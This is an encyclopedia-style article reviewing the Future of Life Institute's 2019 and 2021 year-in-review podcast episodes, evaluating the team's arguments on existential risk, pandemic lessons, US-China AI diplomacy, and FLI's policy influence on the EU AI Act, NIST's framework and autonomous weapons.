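# Lucas Perry's year-in-review podcast episodes with Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute team

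## The episodes and the people who speak in them

Lucas Perry, a project manager at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), hosted two podcast episodes in which he and his colleagues looked back over the past year and said what they wanted from the next. FLI published *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* on 28 December 2019 and *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* on 8 January 2021. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and FLI's president at the time, speaks in both. A related episode from October 2021 covers FLI's new grants programme.

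The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that gives 2014 as its founding year in a note attached to Ariel Conn's *Nuclear Risk In The 21st Century* (2016), a podcast conversation with Perry. Conn ran FLI's media work at the time. In its podcast feed description, FLI names AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as the dangers it works on. It makes grants, runs educational outreach, and lobbies at the United Nations, in the US government and in European Union institutions.

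The terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" recur throughout the episodes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great worldwide harm that humanity might survive. The speakers did not always agree on how much harm counts as a global catastrophe. In January 2021, Perry said that COVID-19 had fallen short of a global catastrophic risk, while Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called the pandemic a global catastrophe, though almost a best case of one. FLI also uses the term "existential hope" for reasons to expect, and work towards, a very good long-term future. In a post announcing its review of 2016, FLI called existential hope the flip side of existential risk.

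Tegmark described FLI as his work for nights and weekends. In his day job at MIT, he had moved from cosmology to AI, and his group was trying to make capable but opaque AI systems easier to understand. He traced his commitment to a 2014 New Year's resolution to stop complaining about things unless he also put real effort into changing them.

By the end of 2019, Perry had been at FLI for about four years. He supported research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), worked on advocacy and the practical running of FLI's projects, and helped organise the review of grant applications. He was already hosting the AI Alignment Podcast, which was for technical researchers and interested outsiders, when he took on the more general FLI Podcast.

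| Speaker | Work at FLI | December 2019 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | President and co-founder | Yes | Yes |
| Anthony Aguirre | Co-founder; head of AI policy; physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz | Yes | Yes |
| Lucas Perry | Project manager and podcast host | Yes | Yes |
| Jared Brown | Senior adviser for government affairs | Yes | Yes |
| Emilia Javorsky | Lethal autonomous weapons; physician and scientist | Yes | Yes |
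| Tucker Davey | Communication about advanced AI | Yes | Yes |
| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Co-founder and treasurer; social psychologist | Yes | No |
| Jessica Cussins Newman | AI policy specialist | Yes | No |
| Kirsten Gronlund | Editorial director | Yes | No |
| Ian Rusconi | Podcast editor and producer | Yes | No |
| David Nicholson | Future of Life Award | No | Yes |

### How the two episodes run

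The 2019 episode lasts about an hour and forty minutes. Perry asks his colleagues about their roles, their motives, the results they hope for, their favourite work of 2019, the 2020 projects that excite them, and their reasons for existential hope. The favourites take up nearly twenty-two minutes and the plans for 2020 about thirteen. Perry, Davey, Tegmark and Aguirre all named a January 2019 conference in Puerto Rico on making advanced AI beneficial among their favourites. Javorsky, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark picked a workshop on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human making the decision.

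The 2021 episode is shorter, at about an hour. Perry asked each person about their favourite FLI project of 2020, the biggest lessons of the year, and what was needed in 2021 to improve existential safety. Tegmark and Nicholson both chose the Future of Life Award, FLI's $50,000 prize for people who protected humanity with little recognition, which in 2020 went to two men who helped eradicate smallpox. Davey chose editing a biography of one of them, the Soviet virologist Viktor Zhdanov. Aguirre chose a paper on whose interests AI assistants serve, Javorsky chose a United Nations process on digital cooperation, and Brown chose a set of responses to the European Union's plans for AI law. Perry chose the podcasts and a video.

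In the 2019 episode, Perry asked speakers which of FLI's own project directions excited them for the coming year, and Gronlund, for instance, named a new website. In 2021 he asked what was "crucial and needed" in the coming year, and most of the replies were demands on governments, companies and society at large. Aguirre and Brown, however, tied their answers to specific work they would be doing themselves.

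### Where the format came from

FLI had been making year-end reviews since 2016, with Conn as host. For the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016), Conn spent a couple of weeks interviewing founders and core staff about their highlights of the year and hopes for the next, then joined the answers with narration. Eight people speak in it, including Conn. Perry, then a project coordinator, chose as his highlight a campaign that had helped the City of Cambridge, near Boston, move its $1 billion portfolio out of companies that make nuclear weapons. Tegmark spoke of a race between the growing power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it. He was still promoting this idea in 2019, under the name "wisdom race".

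Conn kept the same arrangement for the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017). It mainly covered FLI's January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, which produced the Asilomar Principles, 23 statements on how people should develop and use AI. The staff also used the episode to announce a new round of grants for research on the safety of very advanced AI.

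The following year, Conn turned mostly to speakers from outside the Future of Life Institute (FLI). She interviewed six people over several days for *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018) and merged the recordings. Besides Conn, only Tegmark and Aguirre were from FLI. The other speakers were the entrepreneur Gaia Dempsey, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, the podcaster Josh Clark, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the episode is about technology and the long-term future in general, and part of it reviews FLI's own year.

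Tegmark listed four results for 2018. Leading companies, universities and researchers had signed FLI's pledge not to build lethal autonomous weapons. FLI had distributed $2 million from Elon Musk among ten research groups working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. California had endorsed the Asilomar Principles. And FLI had given its award to the family of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that an alert of incoming American missiles was false. The United States refused Petrov's son a visa for the ceremony in New York, so he attended by Skype.

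Aguirre was more interested in how two of these came about. California's legislators had approached FLI, which Aguirre took as a sign that policymakers wanted to act on AI but did not know what to do. Aguirre did not think the pledge's signatories had been planning to build such weapons. The pledge was useful, in Aguirre's view, because it set a norm like the one that keeps biotechnology companies away from biological weapons, though regulation was probably necessary too.

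For 2019, Tegmark wanted more collaboration on AI safety research, ways to spread the gains from an AI-driven economy, and an end to the "us versus them" attitude between the United States, China and Russia. He hoped AI researchers around the world would agree on goals that political leaders could support. Aguirre wanted people to describe the futures they would like and argue over them. He complained, with some self-mockery, about the habit of talking about the need to talk.

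Perry modeled his own episode on this 2018 one. In December 2019 he called it "similar to this one" and said it was the FLI Podcast's second most popular episode to date. His main change was to replace the outside guests with the staff, who had spoken in the 2016 and 2017 episodes.

### The end of the reviews and the change of host

Perry's version of the review ran for only two episodes. There was no team review for 2021. The Future of Life Institute's episode list has nothing between 2 November 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed the state of the field, and 26 January 2022, when the philosopher David Chalmers discussed virtual worlds.

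Perry left soon afterwards. Jones (2022) wrote in *FLI February 2022 Newsletter* that Perry would be "moving on from FLI very soon" and wished him well, but gave no reason. The same newsletter advertised for a podcast host and director. After an episode on 4 March 2022 with Daniela and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, the podcast published no episodes for seven months. It returned on 6 October with the Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022), in which Gus Docker introduced himself as the new host. The Future of Life Institute announced the relaunch to its subscribers in November, in its *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022). Docker is still host and director, according to the institute's podcast site.

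### What the answers can be evidence of

In both of Perry's episodes the staff mostly answered one after another, and he rarely pressed them. His follow-up questions in 2019 usually asked speakers to elaborate, as when he asked what Gronlund had learned from FLI's climate series. He came closest to challenging someone when Rusconi wanted more public discussion of ethical decision-making. Perry replied that he would first want to know how many of a person's daily decisions involve explicit ethical thought, and guessed that few do. Rusconi agreed, and they moved on. In 2021 Perry asked only one follow-up question, inviting Tegmark to comment on humanity's difficulty in learning from catastrophes.

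The episodes leave some small discrepancies unresolved. Javorsky said that the autonomous weapons workshop had produced a roadmap with four components, but a few minutes later Tegmark spoke of five sets of recommendations. The recordings are also heavily edited, so the editors could in principle have cut a disagreement. Rusconi explained that removing pauses, noises and stumbles could by itself shorten an FLI conversation by as much as half, before the editors took out digressions.

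A more serious gap, for anyone judging FLI's record, is that no speaker compares the previous year's plans with their results. Listeners can sometimes make the comparison themselves. Dempsey had announced an Augmented Intelligence Summit for March 2019, and Davey counted it among the best things of that year. In 2019, Brown was looking forward to helping carry out a United Nations recommendation on AI, which became Javorsky's favourite project of 2020. But the speakers don't mention plans that slipped. Gronlund's website redesign, which was expected to be a highlight of 2020, does not come up in the 2021 episode. FLI announced a redesigned site in November 2022.

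The speakers did more than promote their employer. Aguirre said that some of the projects conceived in Puerto Rico were sitting idle because there were too few people to do them, and twice warned that the cooperative people one meets through FLI are not a representative sample. Davey said in 2021 that much of the apparent progress in AI safety might be false. Such admissions make the episodes a fairly good guide to what the staff believed and cared about. But the episodes offer only the staff's own account of whether FLI's work had any effect, and that account needs checking against what governments and companies later did.

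### Perry's case for outreach, and the size of the audience

In the 2021 episode, Perry argued for outreach, the kind of work he did. He said that people who spend their days among specialists in existential risk easily overestimate how much everyone else knows about it. His experience in 2020 had convinced him that neither the public nor governments understood the subject even in simple terms, so they did not take it seriously, and that put everyone in danger. He concluded that outreach had to aim at both the general public and the people in government who can shape laws or set up institutions. Without basic awareness, he thought, it would be hard to get anything done or to draw people into the work.

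His solution was to mix long interviews with specialists and conversations with famous guests who would bring their own listeners. In 2020 the guests included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. This mix had a broader appeal than the AI Alignment Podcast, although that series also covered large questions. Its most popular episode by the end of 2019 was a discussion of moral realism with the philosopher Peter Singer.

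Perry reported over 200,000 listens for FLI's podcasts in 2019. A year later, he reported about 300,000 for 2020 and growth of 23%. The later figures imply about 244,000 listens in 2019, which is consistent with "over 200,000", but Perry did not say what counted as a listen or whether both totals covered the same series. FLI ran three series in 2019, the two that Perry hosted and *Not Cool*. Kumar (2020) reported in *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter* that Conn had interviewed more than 30 climate experts for *Not Cool*.

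The video that Perry named alongside the podcasts reached more people than all the podcasts combined. FLI worked on it with the video channel Pindex, and the actor Stephen Fry appears in it. The video, whose title mentions an "$8 Trillion Coronavirus Mistake", introduces the existential risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It had about a million views on YouTube by January 2021, far fewer than *Slaughterbots*, FLI's short film about autonomous weapons, which Tegmark said in 2017 had passed forty million.

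These figures count plays by Perry's public audience and don't show whether listeners changed their minds. The only evidence about officials is Brown's testimony from 2019. Brown found it hard to see what the podcasts, website and newsletter ultimately achieved, but had heard from various people that leading policymakers and researchers were following them.

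## How the team argued that existential risk deserves attention

### The wisdom race and the zero-sum argument

Tegmark mainly argued that humanity now has the technology to destroy itself, so its survival depends on how wisely people use that technology. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2019 episode, he called technology a tool, neither good nor evil, and said that trying to stop it "just ain't going to happen". He proposed instead to win the "wisdom race" by making wisdom grow faster than power. He contrasted the Stone Age, when life would be much the same 200 years later whatever anyone did, with the present, when people could end civilisation or help life flourish for billions of years.

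Tegmark gave no measure of wisdom or power, so nobody can check which is ahead in the race between them. The race metaphor also allows for slowing the technology down until wisdom catches up. Tegmark passed over this strategy in 2019, but FLI adopted it in 2023, when it called for a pause in AI development.

Tegmark also thought that political leaders wrongly treated technology as zero-sum, meaning that one side could gain only what the other lost. People live better than they did 300 years ago because of antibiotics and better ways to produce food and keep warm, and nobody had to become poorer for that to happen. AI could bring far larger gains, but a war fought with such technology would ruin both sides. He concluded that the United States and China would either both win or both lose, and that no third outcome was "particularly likely". In 2021 he added that people today do not care which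 of two ancient powers won a war, only that they did not wipe out humanity. When critics called him a dreamer because countries have different goals, he replied that almost every country had adopted the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending extreme poverty.

The argument works for health and wealth, but less well for power. A country can grow richer and still fall under another's control. The ancient war looks unimportant now because it happened thousands of years ago, but it presumably mattered a great deal to the people who lost it. A lead in AI might also last much longer than one in earlier technologies, if advanced AI helps its owner build better AI and weapons before others catch up.

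Earlier in the 2019 episode, Tegmark had himself described an outcome in which one side wins and everyone else loses. He asked listeners to imagine their "least favorite leader" with artificial general intelligence, able to impose their will on the rest of the Earth. He may have thought this improbable, but he did not explain why. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Aguirre said FLI worried about power concentrating in a few AI companies, in a government that used AI to suppress dissent, or in AI systems themselves.

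A weaker version of Tegmark's claim holds despite these objections. The two countries share a strong interest in avoiding catastrophe but are in conflict over who leads. Each may therefore keep racing for fear that the other will, even if both would prefer a slower race.

### American and Chinese talks in autumn 2026

By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were both cooperating and competing over AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that officials had just held their first AI dialogue, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

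During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to meet again by November and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both points in *Urgent* (2026). However, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw value in the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating, though the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

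The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In an interview afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and said that American labs had to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the military agreement would work.

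These contacts support Tegmark's view that rivals can find common interests in AI, but they do not suggest that either government has stopped trying to win. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made bold joint action very difficult. Companies felt the same pressure. When Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic that month, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

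### From optimism to "backsliding"

Perry ended the 2019 episode with reasons for hope. Drawing on Steven Pinker, he said that poverty, global health, education and the conversation about existential risk were improving on average. He thought the world seemed to be getting worse largely because people had more information about its problems. He also found hope in the steady discovery of new problems, since a civilisation that encountered none would be stagnating.

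A year later, Tegmark said that the world was "backsliding, making negative progress on existential risk mitigation" because technology companies had too much influence over the rules for AI and relations between the United States and China had become dramatically worse in 2020 after decades of relative harmony. The decline in relations was less of a change than he made it sound. In December 2019 he had already warned that falling trade, visa problems and separate internets were splitting the world into eastern and western zones.

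The two assessments are compatible, because Perry was describing average living conditions and Tegmark the danger of a disaster. Life can improve for most people in most years while the chance of a catastrophe rises, so Perry's evidence gave little reassurance about existential risk. The pandemic also shook Perry's confidence. In 2021 he said he used to have more faith in the stability of human systems and the competence of the institutions that run them.

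### What COVID-19 could and could not show

Most of the team concluded from the pandemic that governments might well fail against a worse threat. Specialists had warned governments about pandemics many times, and this one was mild by historical standards. Aguirre compared its fatality rate of under 1% with smallpox's 30%. Many governments nonetheless failed at basic tasks and, as Tegmark put it, bore enormous costs while still suffering a massive human toll. Aguirre thought it "not at all clear" that governments would have done much better against a disease as deadly as smallpox.

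One reply is that a deadlier disease might have frightened governments and the public into acting sooner. Some countries also did well against COVID-19. Tegmark praised South Korea, which he said had suffered about 500 deaths in a population of over 50 million without a full lockdown. His number was somewhat out of date, since the official toll passed 500 in the second half of November 2020 and 1,000 in early January 2021, just before FLI published the episode. His point still stands, because 1,000 deaths was about 20 per million people, compared with more than 1,000 per million in the United States.

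Tegmark credited South Korea's success against COVID-19 to its memory of SARS, but the country had only a handful of SARS cases in 2003 and no deaths. The 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related disease, probably mattered more. It infected 186 people there and killed 38. This explanation still fits his theory that societies prepare for what they remember. The theory also suggests that they will prepare poorly for existential risks, because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

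The pandemic also revealed strengths. Aguirre admired the scientific work on vaccines and the rapid move to online life, and Brown was impressed by how well ordinary people adapted. Brown concluded that the field should work harder on helping societies cope with disasters they fail to prevent. Aguirre concluded that the technical work was excellent but the institutions that had to fund it and put it to use were poor.

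COVID-19 provides much less evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is. That probability is the chance that a dangerous system appears multiplied by the chance that people then fail to contain it. Suppose someone puts the first at 1% and the second at 20%, for a total risk of 0.2%. If the pandemic persuades them that failure is three times as likely, at 60%, the total rises to 0.6%. The 1% still has to come from evidence about AI, because the pandemic doesn't show whether advanced AI will escape human control. The two chances aren't fully separate, though, since weak institutions may also let companies build dangerous systems.

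Tegmark offered separate evidence about AI in the Future of Life Institute's 2021 episode. He pointed to rapid progress, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and to the harm he thought social media algorithms had done to democracy by feeding people whatever made them angry. These examples show that AI was becoming more powerful and that companies can cause harm without intending it, but they don't show how likely extinction is.

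Javorsky and Davey hoped that people who had lived through one disaster would take warnings of others more seriously. Tegmark had predicted something similar in 2019, when he told AI policy researchers not to despair if leaders ignored them. He said that something bad would eventually happen, and leaders would then use whatever plans the experts had ready. This advice is sensible only if the first serious disaster leaves people able to respond. FLI cited the pandemic again in 2021 to justify its grants programme.

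### Aguirre's expected-value case

Aguirre argued that a catastrophe can deserve attention even if it is unlikely. He wanted more people to understand expected value, which is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its size, summed over all of them. He complained that institutions tend to plan for the most likely scenario. If the chance of a pandemic in a decade is 10%, the most likely scenario is a decade without one, and an institution that plans only for that scenario will not prepare for a pandemic.

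He spoke of a loss of tens of trillions of dollars and of spending tens or hundreds of billions to prevent it. If the loss would be $20 trillion and has a 10% chance of happening over the decade, the expected loss is $2 trillion. A programme costing less than $2 trillion is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. Spending $100 billion breaks even if it cuts the probability from 10% to 9.5%, since half a percent of $20 trillion is $100 billion. It also breaks even if the probability stays at 10% but better preparation reduces the damage from $20 trillion to $19 trillion.

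This is a strong case for pandemic preparation, even without counting the value of the lives saved. The low break-even point leaves room for considerable error in the estimates. Aguirre called planning for the most likely scenario "provably not correct", which is fair, although the standard proofs concern the value people place on outcomes rather than money. That difference probably strengthens his case, since a society would pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss.

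The calculation is harder to apply to human extinction. Pandemics have happened often enough that their frequency can be roughly estimated, and governments know some measures that help, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe. ABC News reported that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10%, but the analysts it interviewed disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was. The possible loss is so large that even a tiny reduction in risk would justify a great deal of spending. If $100 billion lowered the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people alive, at $1.25 million each. US agencies often value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. But nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so the calculation can't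 be used to tell a useful AI safety project from a useless one.

### Metaculus and Improve the News

Good decisions about existential risk need trustworthy estimates, and Aguirre thought that the information system was "fundamentally broken". He said that what spreads depends on outrage and advertising revenue, and hardly at all on what is true. He hoped to fix this with two projects, Metaculus and Improve the News.

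Metaculus, which Aguirre helped start at the same time as FLI, is a website where people estimate the probability of future events and build a public record of their accuracy. In 2019 he wanted to extend it to disputes about the present. Users would predict how people would see a contested claim in five, ten or fifteen years, once they were calmer about it. He hoped a good record would eventually earn the site the trust that older institutions had lost. But some disputes stay heated, and later generations can agree on something false. The site can also be right for years without reaching the people who distrust it.

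Metaculus became a leading forecasting site, but when Filan asked in 2025 how useful it had been to FLI, Aguirre answered "surprisingly little". A forecast of 70% rarely leads to a different decision from one of 80%. He had found more value in turning a vague worry into a precise question, and in learning who predicts well. But he believed some people left Ukraine because Metaculus gave a higher probability of war there than most people did. He also thought its forecasts for the arrival of AGI influenced the priorities of AI safety researchers. In the interview he discussed Metaculus only as a forecasting tool, and did not mention the plan to settle disputes about the present.

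Tegmark founded Improve the News (later renamed Verity), a news site that let readers compare coverage from different political viewpoints. Its articles set out the facts first and then the competing interpretations, sometimes with a forecast from Metaculus. Aguirre had asked for a similar service, which he expected fairly few people to use at first.

### The Future of Life Award and smallpox

Tegmark described the Future of Life Award as a correction to ordinary prizes, which go to people who make something happen rather than to those who prevent a disaster, because prevention leaves nothing to see. The first award, in 2017, went to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who helped prevent a nuclear attack on American ships in 1962. The 2019 award went to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson for helping bring about the ban on biological weapons.

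The award was meant to show how close the world had come to disaster and to encourage others to act as the winners had. Tegmark told young people that, "if push comes to shove", they should follow their own moral principles, as Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov had. This advice relies on hindsight, because FLI can pick out the officers whose independent judgement proved right, but an officer who trusts a mistaken judgement could start a war. The near misses are better evidence that the safeguards were too weak than that people should rely on individual conscience.

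The 2020 award supported a different argument, that rivals can cooperate against a common threat. Viktor Zhdanov urged the World Health Organization to fight smallpox during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union and the United States both joined the effort. The American doctor Bill Foege developed a strategy of finding and containing outbreaks. Nicholson, who ran the award, stressed that the campaign also needed the trust of ordinary people in developing countries. He found such trust lacking in the response to COVID-19.

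Tegmark said that smallpox killed 15 million people in 1967, the year he was born, but that appears to be the number of cases. The WHO usually estimates 10 to 15 million cases and about 2 million deaths for that year. He also said that eradication had saved 200 million lives. There is no official count, because the number depends on what would have happened without eradication. At 2 million deaths a year, the total from the last natural case in 1977 until 2020 would be about 86 million. Population growth would raise that total and continued vaccination would lower it, so 200 million looks high, though eradication has saved an enormous number of lives on any estimate.

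The eradication of smallpox is good evidence that hostile governments can work together, but it was an unusually easy case. Neither superpower gained an economic or military advantage from letting the disease spread, whereas both the United States and China expect advantages from AI. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, and the record there is worse. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly continued a large weapons programme. Zhdanov's life also complicates the smallpox example. According to Davey, who had edited the biography by Zhdanov's wife, the KGB obstructed his contacts with foreign scientists and put him under such pressure that he suffered a fatal stroke.

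### Nicholson's dissent

Nicholson was the only speaker in the 2021 episode who doubted that the team's way of arguing could work. People who believe in nuclear deterrence think the weapons keep their country safe and give it power. He said that telling them about existential risk, the cost of the arsenals, or the damage from a war would not bring disarmament any closer. In his view, these arguments all rest on the assumption that the weapons are objects under human control, which he did not believe.

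He blamed "technical thinking", a detached, scientific way of seeing the world that he thought had taken hold in the 20th century. His example was the usual advice for people addicted to social media, which is to delete apps, install others that monitor usage, and turn off notifications. This advice leaves out the question of how the technology came to shape people's lives. He wanted people to ask that question about nuclear weapons, AI, climate change and biological weapons, then rethink their values and tell "better stories about the future".

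Nicholson was right about a weakness in the appeal to existential risk. Supporters of deterrence already accept that nuclear war would be terrible, and their theory depends on that. They disagree with him about whether nuclear weapons make war more or less likely, so describing the horror more vividly does not answer them.

Nicholson's wider criticism is less convincing. The false alarm Petrov faced in 1983 is a technical fact, and it challenges deterrence directly by showing how a war could start by mistake. Nicholson relied on the same kind of evidence when he said existing procedures show a lack of control. Warnings about the scale of a catastrophe can sometimes move people who command nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that scientists' models of nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, had been a great stimulus for him to act. Nicholson did not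 say which values he wanted people to adopt, or how new stories would persuade a government to give up its weapons, and Perry did not ask him.

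## The AI policies the team worked for, and what became of them

Nicholson hoped for better stories, but most of his colleagues worked on consultations, draft standards and committee texts. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2019 episode, Brown said he sought "as many small wins as possible" because he believed marginal changes add up.

### Europe and the AI that keeps learning

In 2020 Brown worked on FLI's response to the European Commission's White Paper on AI, in which the Commission first sketched what became the EU's AI Act. Regulators usually check a product once, before it goes on sale. Brown worried about AI systems that keep learning from their users, because the system in use a year later may differ from the one that passed the check.

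The Future of Life Institute's *Additional Comments on the "White Paper"* (2020) compares a voice assistant whose copies all run on one central model with office cleaning robots that learn separately in each building. The voice assistant's maker can watch the central model change. The robots are harder to supervise because their maker may not see what any one of them has learned, and there is no longer a single model to test. FLI conceded that such products were still uncommon.

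FLI wanted officials to set a date for retesting each such system. Makers would have to monitor their products after sale, much as drug companies track side effects. FLI also suggested auditing a random sample of robots that learn separately.

FLI also wanted to restrict two legal defences. The first protects a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. FLI replied that everyone already knows these systems can develop in unforeseen ways. The second protects a maker if the defect arose after sale. FLI argued that learning after sale is what the customer paid for. It would still have excused a maker whose customer had cut off safety updates or deliberately trained the system to do harm.

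The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no fixed retesting date of this kind. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the provider of a high-risk system can describe in advance how the system will change as it learns. Changes that the provider has planned and assessed in advance need no new assessment, but other changes need one if they may affect the system's compliance with the Act. This takes less work than routine retesting, but it works only if someone notices when a system has changed in ways the plan didn't cover. Providers must therefore monitor their systems after sale, and the Act's text, which the Future of Life Institute publishes on a website, lists continued learning as one reason.

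CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a hospital example of what this arrangement can miss in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). One AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and other companies' systems use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first company updates its model within its approved plan, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The other systems have not changed, but they now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them on. The alarms may therefore work less well, yet no single change requires a new assessment.

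The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so nobody yet knows how well they will work. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI meant only for convenience or better performance.

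FLI got more of what it wanted on liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, which settles a question FLI had raised. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) explains that a product that keeps learning can be defective, and that its maker may be liable if it develops harmful behaviour. Makers generally can't escape liability for later defects caused by software they still control. They can still use the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, but with new limits (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

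It is hard to credit FLI with these results. The Commission had already written in the White Paper that systems that learn might need repeated assessments, and FLI quoted the passage with approval. The law blog Inside Privacy also listed new risk assessments for self-learning AI among the Commission's ideas. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of FLI's partners, made a similar point in its *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*. FLI's argument against the scientific-knowledge defence came largely from the Commission's own expert group.

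FLI has a better claim to influence over the rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT that can do many tasks. The Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for these models. In October 2022, FLI published an open letter in which ten civil society organisations asked for duties on the companies that build them, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). Some governments tried to exempt the most powerful models in late 2023. FLI campaigned against the exemption, and the governments' attempt failed. Developers of general-purpose models now have specific duties. The strictest require companies to test the largest models for systemic risks, including by trying to make them misbehave (Fortune, 2025).

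Others also campaigned against the exemption, and ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists its defeat among that group's achievements. A critical essay, *AI Safety* (2024), argues that enthusiasm for AI safety made the Act worse by drawing attention away from harm that opaque systems already do to people. This is some outside evidence that the wider movement influenced the Act, though the essay relies mainly on a change of wording in official statements.

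### Washington and the NIST framework

Brown was most confident about FLI's influence on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards. In 2019 NIST wrote a plan for the government's part in setting AI standards, and FLI and its partners sent comments. Brown said that advocates rarely find out whether they persuaded anyone, but that this time he knew "for a fact" that they had, because he had talked to the lead authors and could see the effect in the final text. He did not say which passages had changed, so listeners could not check his claim.

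FLI then supported the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The law authorised nearly $6.5 billion for AI research over five years, including $390 million for NIST, according to the *FLI January 2021 Newsletter* (2021). Congress also gave NIST two years to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Brown said in the 2021 episode that people concerned with existential risk "have to come to the table".

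NIST published the framework in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the risks in context), measure and manage. In a passage that goes well beyond ordinary product safety, NIST wrote that if an AI system presents catastrophic risks, its developers should stop work on it until they can manage them. FLI had wanted such language, as had researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Cussins Newman, FLI's former policy specialist. The researchers had published detailed advice on catastrophic risk while NIST was drafting the framework.

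The framework is still voluntary, but some laws now give companies a reason to use it. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, however, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The Future of Life Institute had also sent proposals for that plan, and its policy page lists "protect the presidency from AI loss-of-control" among its aims.

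Brown also opposed a 2019 proposal by the US housing department to shield landlords and lenders from some discrimination claims if they relied on approved algorithms. Brown feared that a bank officer who thought an algorithm had wrongly rejected someone would not dare to overrule it, because the bank would then lose the protection. The department dropped the defences for algorithms from its final rule in 2020, but it had received tens of thousands of comments, so how much FLI influenced the result is unknown.

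### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

Recommendation 3C was the AI recommendation in a United Nations report on digital cooperation. As the "co-champion" from civil society, FLI worked with France, Finland and two UN bodies to refine and promote it. Javorsky was most excited by the line that life-and-death decisions must not be delegated to machines.

The UN panel included that line in its June 2019 report, before the Secretary-General's office chose champions for the recommendations, so it did not result from FLI's work as co-champion. FLI may have had some influence earlier, when it took part in the panel's consultations. The recommendation does not bind any government.

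The workshop on lethal autonomous weapons was a more original contribution. Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark held it at their house in 2019 and invited people who had argued publicly for and against such weapons, including Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thinks machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, and Stuart Russell, who wants a ban. The guests had to write down anything they all agreed would reduce the risk of terrorism or instability.

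They published their roadmap in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. It has five parts, which supports Tegmark's count over Javorsky's:

- a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions
- principles for human involvement in the use of force
- ways to prevent accidental escalation
- measures to keep the weapons from criminals and terrorists
- research on reducing harm to civilians

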